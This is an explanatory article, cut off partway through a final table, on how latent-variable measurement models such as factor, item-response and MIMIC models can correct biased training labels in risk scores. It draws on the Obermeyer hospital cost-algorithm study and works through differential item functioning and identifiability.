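# Measurement models with latent variables for fairer risk predictions

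## Why a single recorded outcome can misjudge one group's risk

A risk prediction estimates how likely a person is to fall ill, commit another offence, fail a course or default on a loan. Developers usually make one by fitting a statistical model to past records so that it reproduces a recorded outcome, called the label. The label often differs from the outcome people care about. Hospitals record bills and diagnoses rather than illness, and courts record arrests rather than offences. Measurement models with latent variables, long used in psychology and the social sciences, treat the outcome of interest as an unobserved quantity and infer it from several imperfect records together. Researchers on algorithmic fairness use these models to correct for labels that are less accurate for one group of people than for another, which make predictions less accurate for that group too.

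### A score for illness that predicted spending

American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems rely on commercial software that scores patients by risk. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one such product with unusually complete data. They had the scores, the input data, the outcome the developer had chosen to predict, and the patients' later medical records.

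The sample consisted of insured patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 43,539 identified as White and 6,079 as Black. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score were automatically put forward for enrolment in the programme. For those above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent background data to the patient's primary care doctor and asked whether the programme would help.

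Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so the score did not measure need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was also 5.7 mmHg higher, and their glycated haemoglobin, a marker of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher.

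To measure the consequence, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swapping patients at the cut-off. They compared a White patient just above it with a Black patient just below it, and gave the Black patient the place if that patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This rise is better read as a benchmark than as a forecast for any real score, because the swap uses the conditions that patients turned out to have, which cannot be known in advance. The article's abstract, however, presents the rise as the effect of remedying the disparity.

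The problem was the label the developer had trained the model to predict, which was a patient's total medical spending in the next year. The inputs came from one year's insurance claims (diagnoses, procedures, medications, costs, age and sex, but not race). The model predicted spending well, and about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059, so an audit comparing predicted with actual spending would have found almost nothing wrong.

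Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year on average than White patients, and $1,144 less when the researchers held the specific conditions constant. So when a Black patient and a White patient have the same spending, the Black patient is on average sicker, but a model that predicts spending correctly gives them the same score. Predicting spending more accurately would not have closed this difference in illness. Leaving race out of the inputs did not close it either, presumably because other inputs, such as last year's costs, carry much of the same information.

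Black patients in the sample cost more on average than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker, with an average of 1.90 active conditions against 1.20. The shortfall in spending on Black patients appears only when one compares equally sick patients, which requires a second measure of illness.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two reasons why less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. One is poverty, which keeps even insured people from getting care because of problems with transport, working hours and child care. The other is the relationship between Black patients and the health system. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, in which more of them took up recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black.

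The doctors who reviewed the referrals did not detectably correct this misjudgement. Of the patients in the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from a random draw of patients with the same scores. That difference was well within chance by the researchers' test (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

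### A better label, or several at once

The obvious fix is to predict a different outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, without race as an input, on two thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

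| Label used for training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three perform fairly similarly by the usual measures, and a developer could defend any of them, but the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first to the last. The group chosen for chronic conditions accounts for about a quarter less of total spending than the group chosen for cost, so choosing by chronic conditions is worse for finding expensive patients but better for finding sick ones.

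The researchers then took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients, conditional on the risk score. Together they tried a new label, an index that combined predictions of health and cost, and kept the rest of the model the same. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, which the article reports as an 84% reduction in bias.

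The 84% is the fall in the surplus of recorded conditions among Black patients at equal scores. It does not measure how many more Black patients would get places, or whether anybody's health would improve. The main text of the article gives no weights for the index. If the index's health component was a prediction of chronic conditions, as in the hospital experiments, then some fall was to be expected, because the count used to judge the index closely resembles one of its components. The size of the fall is still impressive for so small a change.

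Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that label bias can be fixed by changing the data rather than the statistical technique. That depends on having a trustworthy label. Two years later, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) acknowledged the limits of the chronic conditions count in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations. Patients have to see a clinician to get a diagnosis, so the barriers that reduce spending can also reduce diagnoses. Even blood pressure is on file only for people who have had it measured. They think these measures are far less biased than cost, but not free of bias, and they advise checking a score against as many of them as possible. If equally sick Black patients are less likely to have a diagnosis, the true gap in illness at the 97th percentile was larger than 26.3%.

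Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* that removing racial bias with respect to one stand-in for health does not guarantee removing it with respect to others, because they reflect different aspects of health. They propose collecting several poor stand-ins, rather than looking for one good one, and treating them all as signs of an underlying state of health that nobody records. This resembles the manufacturer's index, except that the maker of an index decides how much each component counts, whereas a measurement model estimates how strongly each record reflects the underlying state, partly from the data and partly from assumptions.

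### Constructs, indicators and two kinds of error

A construct is the quantity a prediction is meant to be about, such as illness, offending or ability. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use the example of socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others. It cannot be measured directly, but income, wealth, education and occupation all reflect it to some degree. Each of these is an indicator, a recorded variable that reflects the construct with error. A single indicator used in place of the construct is called a proxy. In a statistical model, the latent variable is the unobserved variable that represents the construct, and the measurement model is the set of equations linking it to the indicators. For the hospital patients, the latent variable would be illness, and the indicators might be spending, the number of chronic conditions and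 blood pressure.

Jacobs and Wallach argue that even a developer who simply predicts cost is using a measurement model. Similarly, anyone who uses income as a measure of socioeconomic status has adopted a very crude model in which the two are equal. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, make the same point about ordinary regression on a proxy, which treats the proxy and the true outcome as the same thing. So the hospital score already rested on an assumption about how illness and spending are related, which nobody had written down and which was wrong in a way that depended on race.

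The simplest way to write such an assumption is y = truth + error, where y is the recorded value. The consequences depend on how the error behaves, which Jacobs and Wallach illustrate with height. Someone who measures a person repeatedly with a ruler will be slightly off each time, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but the average of many readings approaches the true height. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles doesn't remove that error, so a comparison of men with women will exaggerate the difference in height.

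The same distinction determines how label error affects predictions, as Mikhaeil and colleagues show for linear regression. If the error is unrelated to the predictors, a model trained on the label learns, on average, the same relationships it would have learned from the true values. The error makes the estimates noisier, but more data compensates for that. If the error is related to a predictor, the model learns the error too, and its predictions are biased in a direction that depends on that predictor. More data then makes the estimates more precise without removing the bias.

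Label bias is this second sort of error, in which errors in the training outcome are related to group membership or to the predictors. The definition includes predictors because the error often depends on something other than the group itself. Mikhaeil and colleagues describe a model that predicts diabetes and is trained on survey answers about whether a doctor has ever diagnosed it. People with diabetes are less likely to have been diagnosed if they lack health insurance, so the error depends on insurance and harms groups that are less often insured.

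*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses arrests to show that extra information can make a prediction worse. Suppose two people have identical arrest records but one lives where the police patrol heavily, and that where people live has little to do with how much crime they commit. Under heavy policing, fewer offences lead to the same arrest record, so the person from the heavily policed area has probably offended less and will probably offend less in future. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again, so a model trained on arrests will use the neighbourhood to raise the risk score of the person who poses the smaller risk. If arrests measured offending with purely random error, this could not happen, and adding information would generally help.

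These examples also differ in the direction of the error. Spending and diagnoses understate illness in people with poor access to care, who then miss out on help. Arrests overstate offending in heavily policed places. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that these tend to be poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data against Black Americans.

A label can also be an accurate record and still be a biased measure of the construct. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, describe the Framingham Risk Score, an early tool for deciding who should take cholesterol-lowering drugs. It predicted coronary heart disease, and did so reasonably well for Black patients. But it did not count heart failure, which is more common among Black people, so it could understate their overall cardiovascular risk.

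Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, regard this kind of bias as harder to detect than others, and a comparison in the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* explains why. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, are designed to measure the right quantity but measure it less accurately in Black patients, so checking accuracy in each group exposes the fault. The hospital score passed that kind of check because the check used the same biased label as the training.

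### What counts as fair

The audit of the hospital score relied on calibration by group, which requires that people with the same risk score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. This definition does not specify which outcome to use, and the score was well calibrated for spending but badly calibrated for illness. The *Playbook* recommends calibration against the true need when places are scarce, because a place given to a healthier patient is then unavailable to a sicker one.

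For other decisions, the score's errors matter. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the score flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the score leaves unflagged. A fairness criterion can require both to be equal across groups. In emergency departments, staff must decide who sees a medical team first. A needless quick assessment does far less harm than a missed heart attack, so the *Playbook* prioritizes sensitivity in this setting. Its researchers found that the triage score used at one academic medical centre caught critical conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients.

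Coots and colleagues object that forcing groups to have equal rates of missed disease can hurt everyone. Their example is lung cancer screening, where the recommended cut-off is an estimated risk of 2%. At that cut-off, screening would miss 44% of Hispanic people who have the disease, 28% of Asian people, 13% of White people and 10% of Black people. Bringing all four figures to about 15% would require lowering the cut-off to 1.1% for Hispanic people and raising it to 2.3% for Black people, with the cut-offs for Asian and White people in between. Some Hispanic people would then have scans expected to do them more harm than good, and some Black people would go without scans worth having. The rates differ because risk is spread differently within each group, so they can be unequal even when every individual estimate is right.

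The objection is strong as long as the estimates are right. When the label is biased, they are wrong, and low sensitivity in one group may be a sign of that bias. But calibration, sensitivity and specificity all compare a score with the true outcome, which is missing in these applications. An auditor has to estimate the true outcome or use another proxy for it, as the hospital study did.

Equal treatment of people with the same predictors can be defined without the true outcome. In Boeschoten and colleagues' hospital example, it means that the chance of referral should not depend on race among patients with the same age, diagnoses, past care and other predictors. They achieve this by including race when fitting the model and then making every prediction as if all patients were of the same race. The commercial score already met this standard, because race was not among its inputs and two patients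 with identical claims got identical scores. Meeting the standard therefore does little to ensure fairness when the label is biased.

Equal treatment can also conflict with calibration when the label is accurate. Coots and colleagues fitted a diabetes model to about 18,000 people in a national health survey that included blood tests, so the label probably captured the disease itself. A model using only age and body mass index underestimated risk for Asian people and overestimated it for White people. Adding race made the estimates considerably more accurate, but it meant treating people with the same age and body mass index differently. The practical difference was small. Both models would have given 94% of people the same screening advice, and the model with race did 0.2% better in a simplified comparison of benefits and costs.

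## How several indicators are combined into one risk score

A measurement model uses the way the indicators vary together to estimate how strongly each one reflects the construct. A risk score requires a further set of equations, because a hospital must calculate it from what it knows about a patient before any of the indicators exist. In the hospital example, the indicators describe illness in the coming year, and the predictors come from the year before.

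### From covariances to loadings

For indicators that take a continuous range of values, such as blood pressure or the logarithm of spending, the standard measurement model is the factor model. It gives each indicator j its own equation:

y_j = τ_j + λ_j η + ε_j

Here y_j is the patient's recorded value for indicator j, and η (eta) is the latent variable, the patient's illness. The intercept τ_j is the expected value for someone with η = 0. The loading λ_j is how much the indicator rises when η rises by one unit. The error ε_j covers everything else that affects the indicator, such as a doctor's tendency to order expensive scans or a patient's nervousness about having their blood pressure taken. It has mean zero and variance θ_j. Each patient has their own η and errors, but the intercepts, loadings and error variances are the same for everybody.

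Illness has no natural unit. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *Item Response Theory* that, for models of this family, an analyst can shift or stretch the latent variable, adjust the intercepts and loadings to compensate, and fit the data exactly as well. The analyst therefore has to fix the scale by convention, usually by giving η a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, or else by setting one loading to 1. Under the first convention, a patient at 1.5 is 1.5 standard deviations sicker than average. This is enough to rank patients for a limited number of places, but η is not a probability, so it can't be compared with a cut-off such as the 2% risk in lung cancer screening.

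Nobody observes η, so an ordinary regression cannot estimate the loadings. The way round this is to assume conditional independence, which means that the indicators are unrelated among people with the same value of η:

p(y_1, y_2 | η) = p(y_1 | η) p(y_2 | η)

One assumption is that, among equally ill patients, those who cost more than expected are no more likely than the rest to have high blood pressure. If that holds, any correlation between cost and blood pressure in the whole population must come from illness. Boeschoten and colleagues note that the data can determine their model of health only under assumptions like this.

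The loadings then follow from some short algebra. When η has variance 1 and the errors are unrelated, the covariance of two indicators is the product of their loadings. Three indicators give three such equations:

σ_12 = λ_1 λ_2, σ_13 = λ_1 λ_3, σ_23 = λ_2 λ_3

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves

λ_1² = σ_12 σ_13 / σ_23

Suppose the indicators each have variance 1 and the covariances are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Then λ_1² is 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so λ_1 is either 0.8 or −0.8. The analyst picks the sign that makes higher values mean sicker, here 0.8, and the other loadings are then 0.6 and 0.5. The variance that the latent variable does not explain is error, so the error variances are 0.36, 0.64 and 0.75.

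Two indicators would not have been enough, because they have only one covariance from which to estimate two loadings. Three indicators have three covariances and three loadings, so the model will nearly always reproduce the covariances perfectly, and a good fit is not evidence that conditional independence holds. Four indicators have six covariances and four loadings, which leaves two covariances to test the model against. Violating conditional independence can badly distort the estimates. For example, Boeschoten and colleagues use both total and avoidable spending as indicators. Because avoidable spending is part of total spending, the two will move together for reasons besides illness, which tends to inflate both loadings.

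### Yes-or-no indicators

Many records are simply yes or no, such as a diagnosis, an arrest or a hospital admission. A straight line suits them badly, because for a sick or healthy enough patient it gives probabilities above 1 or below 0. Item response theory, which grew up around exam questions, uses an S-shaped curve instead:

P(y_j = 1) = logistic(a_j(η − b_j)), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

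*Spatial Dependencies in Item Response Theory* (2025) explains that, for an exam question, b_j is the ability at which a candidate has an even chance of answering correctly, and a_j determines how sharply the chance rises around that point. In medicine, a diagnosis of high blood pressure would have a low b_j, because many mildly ill people have that diagnosis, and kidney dialysis would have a high one. With b_j = 1 and a_j = 2, the probability of a yes rises from 12% at η = 0 to 88% at η = 2. With a_j = 0.5, it rises only from 38% to 62%, so a yes is weak evidence of illness.

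Chen and colleagues show that a factor model becomes an item-response model if one records only whether each indicator passed a threshold, so the parameter a_j corresponds to the loading. The factor model suits continuous indicators and the item-response model suits yes-or-no ones, but one latent variable can have indicators of both kinds, or counts. For instance, *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) infers law students' knowledge partly from an admission test score, modeled as a count, and partly from first-year grades, modeled with a straight line. If the aim is to sort people into those with and without a disease, Chen and colleagues recommend a latent class model, in which the latent variable itself has categories.

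People often use the factor model because it is convenient. Boeschoten and colleagues took logarithms of the most skewed variables, then assumed linear relationships and normally distributed errors throughout. Those assumptions are only a rough approximation for the number of active chronic conditions, which averages between one and two and can't go below zero.

### How much each indicator counts

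Once the analyst has the loadings and error variances, each patient's indicators yield an estimate of η, the latent score. Suppose that before looking at the indicators one expects η to follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance ψ, known as the prior. By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of a given η after seeing the indicators is, apart from a constant,

−(η − m)² / 2ψ − Σ (y_j − τ_j − λ_j η)² / 2θ_j

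This is an upside-down parabola in η, so the updated distribution is normal too, and its mean is at the peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives the posterior-mean latent score:

η̂ = [m/ψ + Σ λ_j(y_j − τ_j)/θ_j] / [1/ψ + Σ λ_j²/θ_j]

The formula is a weighted average of the prior mean and one estimate of illness from each indicator. Indicator j alone gives the estimate (y_j − τ_j)/λ_j, which has weight λ_j²/θ_j. An indicator therefore counts for more when it responds strongly to illness and has little error. The prior mean has weight 1/ψ. In the example with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the three indicators receive about 48%, 15% and 9% of the total weight, and the prior mean receives about 27%.

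*Generalized Linear Factor Score Regression* (Andersson and Yang-Wallentin, 2020) describes this score as the best linear predictor of the latent variable. An index that simply adds up the indicators is less accurate whenever they differ in quality. Even this score leaves a lot of doubt about individuals. The remaining variance, 1 divided by the denominator of the formula, is about 0.27 here, so a patient's true illness will commonly lie half a standard deviation above or below the score.

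The principle is the same for item-response models, but they have no such simple formula, so software computes the posterior mean numerically. In the two-parameter version above, the score depends on a person's answers only through their sum weighted by a_j, so items that discriminate more sharply count for more.

### What happens when one indicator is biased

Suppose that all three loadings and all three error variances are 1, and the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. The cost indicator is 0.6 too low for everyone in group B, and the other two indicators are unbiased. If a patient in group A and a patient in group B both have η = 1, then without random error the patient in group A scores 1 on every indicator, while the patient in group B scores 0.4 on cost and 1 on the other two.

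One way to combine the indicators is the Bartlett score, which drops the prior from the formula for the posterior mean. Loncke, Eichelsheim and colleagues (2018), in *Factor Score Regression With Social Relations Model Components*, explain that this score is right on average for people at any given level of the latent variable if the model is correct. With equal loadings and error variances, the Bartlett score is the average of the indicators, and the posterior mean is that average shrunk towards 0.

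| Score | Patient in group A | Patient in group B | Shortfall for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett, cost alone | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Bartlett, all three indicators | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Posterior mean, cost alone | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Posterior mean, all three indicators | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

Scoring from cost alone understates B's need by 0.6 latent units, and scoring from all three indicators understates it by 0.2. The posterior means seem to show smaller errors and a smaller improvement, but this is only because they squeeze everyone's scores together. When a hospital ranks patients for places, what matters is the shortfall compared with the spread of the scores. By that measure the two methods agree exactly, and the shortfall falls from 0.42 standard deviations to 0.17. (If the model gives each group its own prior mean and estimates it from the indicators, the average posterior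 mean in group B is also off by 0.6 and 0.2.)

So the method has diluted the bias without detecting it. If one of ten indicators were biased by the same amount, the shortfall would be 0.06. If all three indicators ran 0.6 too low for B, their average would too. The dilution also depends on the weights. If cost had an error variance of 0.25 instead of 1, it would get two thirds of the weight in the Bartlett score, and the shortfall would be 0.4.

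That last case is worrying because the weights depend on precision and hardly at all on fairness, so an indicator can be badly wrong about a small group and still look like one of the best available. About 12% of the patients in Obermeyer and colleagues' sample were Black. If cost were 0.6 too low for them alone, a model that ignored race would count this as extra error variance of about 0.04 (0.12 × 0.88 × 0.6²). If the error variance were otherwise 1, this would lower cost's weight by less than 4%.

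One response is to fit the measurement model separately in each group. Kraus and Kern, in *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness*, compare such group-specific models with a pooled model, which has one set of intercepts, loadings and error variances for everyone. In a group-specific model, each group's latent scores are centred on that group's average. This removes the 0.2 shortfall, but also any real difference in average illness. In the hospital data, where Black patients were sicker on average, it would place the average patient of each race at the same level of illness. A less drastic option is to keep the pooled model and give only cost a separate intercept for group B. That removes the whole shortfall if the other indicators are sound.

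### Adding the predictors

The structural model connects illness to what the hospital already knows:

η = γ′x + βs + ζ

Here x is the list of predictors, such as age, earlier diagnoses and last year's spending. The list γ holds one coefficient for each predictor, and γ′x means multiplying each predictor by its coefficient and adding up the results. Group membership s is 1 for people in group B and 0 for people in group A, so β is the average difference in illness between members of B and A who have the same predictors. The last term, ζ (zeta), is the part of next year's illness that cannot be predicted from x.

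Together with the measurement equations, this makes a multiple-indicator, multiple-cause (MIMIC) model. Chen and colleagues reserve that name for models in which group membership can also affect some indicators directly, and call the version without such effects latent regression. Boeschoten and colleagues call their model a MIMIC model with or without these effects. Kottler and Cochran (2025), in *A proxy-based approach for unmeasured confounding in electronic health records research*, use nearly the same equations for a different purpose. They treat vital signs and similar records of emergency patients as indicators of an underlying state of health, then account for that state when estimating whether admitting older people with chest pain benefits them.

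Substituting one equation into the other shows what the combination assumes:

y_j = τ_j + λ_j(γ′x + βs + ζ) + ε_j

In the MIMIC model, each predictor has a single coefficient, and its effect on each indicator is that coefficient multiplied by the indicator's loading. Separate regressions for cost, conditions and blood pressure would give each predictor three unrelated coefficients. The MIMIC model is fitted to the pattern the indicators share, so a predictor that forecasts spending but is unrelated to the other signs of illness should have a modest coefficient. However, the model assumes that every predictor affects the indicators only through illness. Last year's spending may well violate this assumption, since a patient with an expensive doctor probably still has that doctor this year.

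The predictors and the indicators also have to be separate variables. *MIMIC modelling with instrumental variables* (2020) points out that when one variable is both a cause and an indicator, the data no longer determine the model's parameters. Its example is the size of the informal economy, where national income is plausibly both. Health records can usually avoid this problem because they are dated, so last year's spending can be a predictor and this year's an indicator.

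### Joint estimation and the two-step method

In joint estimation, software looks for the intercepts, loadings, error variances and structural coefficients that make the recorded indicators most probable, given the predictors. Because η is unknown, the calculation averages over all its possible values for each patient and does not require computing a latent score.

The two-step method computes a latent score for every patient in the training data. The developer first fits the measurement model alone, then uses the latent score as the label for any prediction algorithm. Kraus and Kern, for example, train a LASSO, a form of regression that drops predictors of little use. Kuha and Bakk (2023), in *Two-step estimation of latent trait models*, call this the naive three-step method because they count the scoring as a separate step. They use "two-step estimation" for a different method, which fixes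 the measurement parameters first and then fits the structural model without computing any scores.

Joint estimation makes full use of the data, but it can lead to what Kuha and Bakk call interpretational confounding. Because everything is fitted at once, the predictors help determine the loadings, and therefore what the latent variable means. If a developer adds five more measures of past spending to the predictors, the latent variable meant to represent illness could come to reflect spending more, even if the indicators stay the same. Fitting the measurement model first prevents this. It also allows the two parts to use different data. A hospital could estimate the loadings from patients with a full set of laboratory results and train the prediction on a larger group, if the same measurement model holds for both.

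Latent scores used as labels contain error, but the prediction algorithm treats them as the truth. Posterior means are also too close to the mean. In the example with three equal indicators, the posterior mean is 0.75 times the indicators' average, so every coefficient the algorithm learns will be about a quarter too small. Bartlett scores avoid this in simple models, which is why *Principled distillation of UK Biobank phenotype data reveals underlying structure*, a study of health traits in a large British research sample, used them wherever the score was the outcome. In Loncke and colleagues' simulations of a complicated model of family relationships, however, posterior means and Bartlett scores both gave biased coefficients when used as the outcome, while joint estimation did not.

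Shrinking every coefficient by a quarter does not change the ranking of patients. Shrinkage matters more when some patients lack some of the indicators. If cost is a patient's only recorded indicator, the posterior mean is 0.5 times that value. At an illness of 1, this patient's expected label is therefore 0.5, compared with 0.75 for an equally ill patient with all three indicators. If sick people in one group have fewer tests, their labels will be too low even when every recorded value is accurate. Bartlett scores do not have this problem, although a score from a single indicator is much noisier.

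*Thinking thrice about sum scores* notes that the two-step method, which fits the measurement model first, also has fewer convergence failures than joint estimation, especially in small samples. In one set of Loncke and colleagues' simulations with only 50 families, joint estimation failed to converge properly in 7.4% of runs. Hospital datasets have tens of thousands of patients, so convergence is a minor reason to prefer the two-step method there. The freedom to use any prediction algorithm is probably a stronger reason.

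### Scoring a new patient

When the hospital has to decide who gets a place, next year's spending and blood pressure do not exist yet. The latent score is therefore out of reach for a new patient, and the risk score has to come from the structural model alone. It is the average illness to expect given the predictors:

risk score = γ′x + βs

By this stage, the indicators have already been used to estimate γ and β. More or better indicators can improve those estimates, but they do not reduce ζ. Software does not always make the distinction obvious. The documentation for *lavPredictY*, a function in the free model-fitting package lavaan, states that the package's older prediction function gives scores for latent variables but ignores the structural model. Users who want forecasts from predictors have to request them separately.

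The developer also has to decide how to handle group membership, s. They can keep s in the formula, so that people with the same predictors get different scores if β is not zero. They can leave s out from the start, as Kraus and Kern do in their simulations, where the predictors are health measures and a latent score for costs. Or they can include s when fitting the model and then fix it at one value for everyone, as Boeschoten and colleagues do. In a linear model, the choice of value doesn't affect the ranking, since changing it moves all the scores up or down by the same amount.

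The table shows how much the choice can matter in a simple example, giving the amount by which the average risk score understates B's need relative to A's. The two groups are equally large, and the only predictor has a coefficient of 1. The predictor has a standard deviation of 1 within each group and averages one unit lower in B. The training label understates illness in B by 0.2, as in the example with one biased indicator.

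| True difference between people with the same predictor | Keep s | Omit s | Fix s for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is sicker by 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Keeping s passes on the label's full error, whatever the true difference between the groups. Fixing s removes all of β. If B is no sicker than A at the same predictor value, the estimated β of −0.2 is entirely label bias, and removing it is correct. If B is sicker by 0.5, the estimate is 0.3, and removing it causes a larger error than leaving the label bias in place. In this example, omitting s gives nearly the same result as fixing it, but the predictor differs between the groups and so absorbs a fifth of β.

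The more the predictors reveal about group membership, the more of β they absorb when s is missing. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* found a related pattern in experiments that added label bias to several datasets. The bias reduced fairness most in datasets whose predictors revealed group membership. In two datasets whose predictors revealed little about it, even the heaviest label bias made no significant difference to the fairness measure.

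The right choice therefore depends on how much of the estimated β reflects a real difference in sickness between the groups. A β of 0.3 could mean that members of B are 0.3 sicker than members of A with the same predictors and the indicators are sound, or equally that they are 0.5 sicker and the indicators understate the difference by 0.2.

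## What data can and cannot reveal about bias in the indicators

Members of group B might have higher blood pressure than members of group A because they are sicker, or their readings might be higher than those of equally sick members of group A. The second situation is differential item functioning (DIF), in which an indicator differs between groups among people with the same value of the latent variable. The name comes from educational testing, where the indicators are test questions, or items. In *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of the statistical methods, Wallin and Huang (2026) warn against equating DIF with unfairness. When an indicator has DIF, researchers need to examine what it records and why.

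Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. This difference suggests DIF in cost only if we assume that the number of recorded conditions reflects illness equally well in both groups. Every test for DIF needs a similar assumption.

### Levels of invariance and tests for DIF

In the factor model, DIF can affect the intercept or the loading. If spending is lower in group B by the same amount at every level of illness, the intercept differs, and statisticians call this uniform DIF. If each extra unit of illness raises spending less in group B, the loading differs and the shortfall grows as patients get sicker. Measurement invariance means that neither the intercept nor the loading differs between groups. Researchers usually test it in steps, each holding more of the measurement model equal across groups.

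| Level | What must be equal in every group | What one can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which indicators reflect which latent variable | Only the structure itself |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly the latent variable is related to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels of the latent variable |
| Strict | Also the error variances | The spread of the recorded values as well as their averages |

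If the first level fails, the groups differ in the constructs measured or in the indicators that measure them, and *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* advises against comparing their scores at all. *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports* treats equal loadings as necessary and sufficient for comparing correlations between latent variables. *The latent structure of depressive symptoms* gives scalar invariance as the minimum for comparing averages. So a hospital needs equal loadings to test whether age predicts illness equally strongly in both groups, and equal intercepts as well to rank patients from both groups in a single queue. Analysts often settle for partial invariance, in which the loadings or intercepts of a few indicators differ between groups and the rest are equal.

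To detect DIF, an analyst compares people from different groups who seem to be at the same level of the latent variable. The Mantel–Haenszel method sorts people by total score and compares the groups' odds of a yes on one indicator within each score band. Logistic regression predicts the indicator from the total score, group membership and their interaction, so it can also detect DIF that varies with the level of the latent variable. In a MIMIC model, the analyst adds a direct effect of group on one indicator and checks whether the fit improves. Wallin and Huang point out that the total score includes indicators that may themselves have DIF, and leaving out the one under study doesn't remove bias in the others.

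These methods often give different results. In *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?*, Borsboom (2006) compared five analyses of the same answers to a short test of cognitive functioning, taken in English or Spanish. All five gave the same result for only 9 of the 21 questions: five showed no differential item functioning (DIF) and four did. One of the four asked patients to repeat "no ifs, ands, or buts", which is harder to say than its Spanish translation. The other three were easier for English speakers. Across the whole test these differences almost cancelled out, so removing the four worst questions could have made the total score more biased.

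Borsboom adds that exact equality between groups is almost never true, so with enough data a significance test will flag every indicator. The hospital study had nearly 50,000 patients, so the size of a difference is far more informative than its p-value. He also notes that how large a difference must be to matter depends on the purpose, and that decisions about individuals require stricter standards than research on averages.

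### Why a shared bias leaves no trace

Disagreement between methods is a smaller problem than one that affects them all. To see why, give each indicator in the factor model its own group shift δ_j, with s again 1 for group B and 0 for group A:

y_j = τ_j + λ_j η + δ_j s + ε_j

A negative δ_j means that, at every level of illness, indicator j is lower on average for group B than for group A. Let η average 0 in group A and κ in group B, so that κ is the true difference in average illness. For any number c, replacing κ by κ − c and every δ_j by δ_j + λ_j c leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.

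To prove it, define a new latent variable η* = η − cs, which is c lower than η for everyone in group B and the same as η for everyone in group A. Its average in group B is κ − c. Putting η* and the new shifts into the equation gives

τ_j + λ_j(η − cs) + (δ_j + λ_j c)s + ε_j = τ_j + λ_j η + δ_j s + ε_j

The two terms in c cancel, so every person has the same recorded values as before. The loadings, the errors and the spread of illness within each group are unchanged. The two versions of the model therefore fit any dataset equally well, however large it is. The proof also works when the model includes predictors, with β, the difference between people with the same predictors, in place of κ. It works for yes-or-no indicators in the item-response model too, because the terms cancel in the same way inside the logistic curve.

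*DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains that this shift is the only thing left undetermined when there are at least three yes-or-no indicators, the latent variable is normally distributed and the loadings are the same in both groups. The average gap between the groups on indicator j is λ_j κ + δ_j, and dividing by the loading gives κ + δ_j/λ_j. Comparing these figures across indicators shows which ones are biased downward relative to the others, but not which, if any, are unbiased.

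Suppose all loadings are 1 and group B is actually sicker by 0.5. The table gives two pairs of explanations, and both explanations in a pair lead to the same data.

| Explanation | True difference κ | Bias in cost, conditions, blood pressure | Recorded gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only cost runs low for B | 0.5 | −0.6, 0, 0 | −0.1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Cost is sound and the others run high for B | −0.1 | 0, 0.6, 0.6 | −0.1, 0.5, 0.5 |
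| All three run low for B | 0.5 | −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 |
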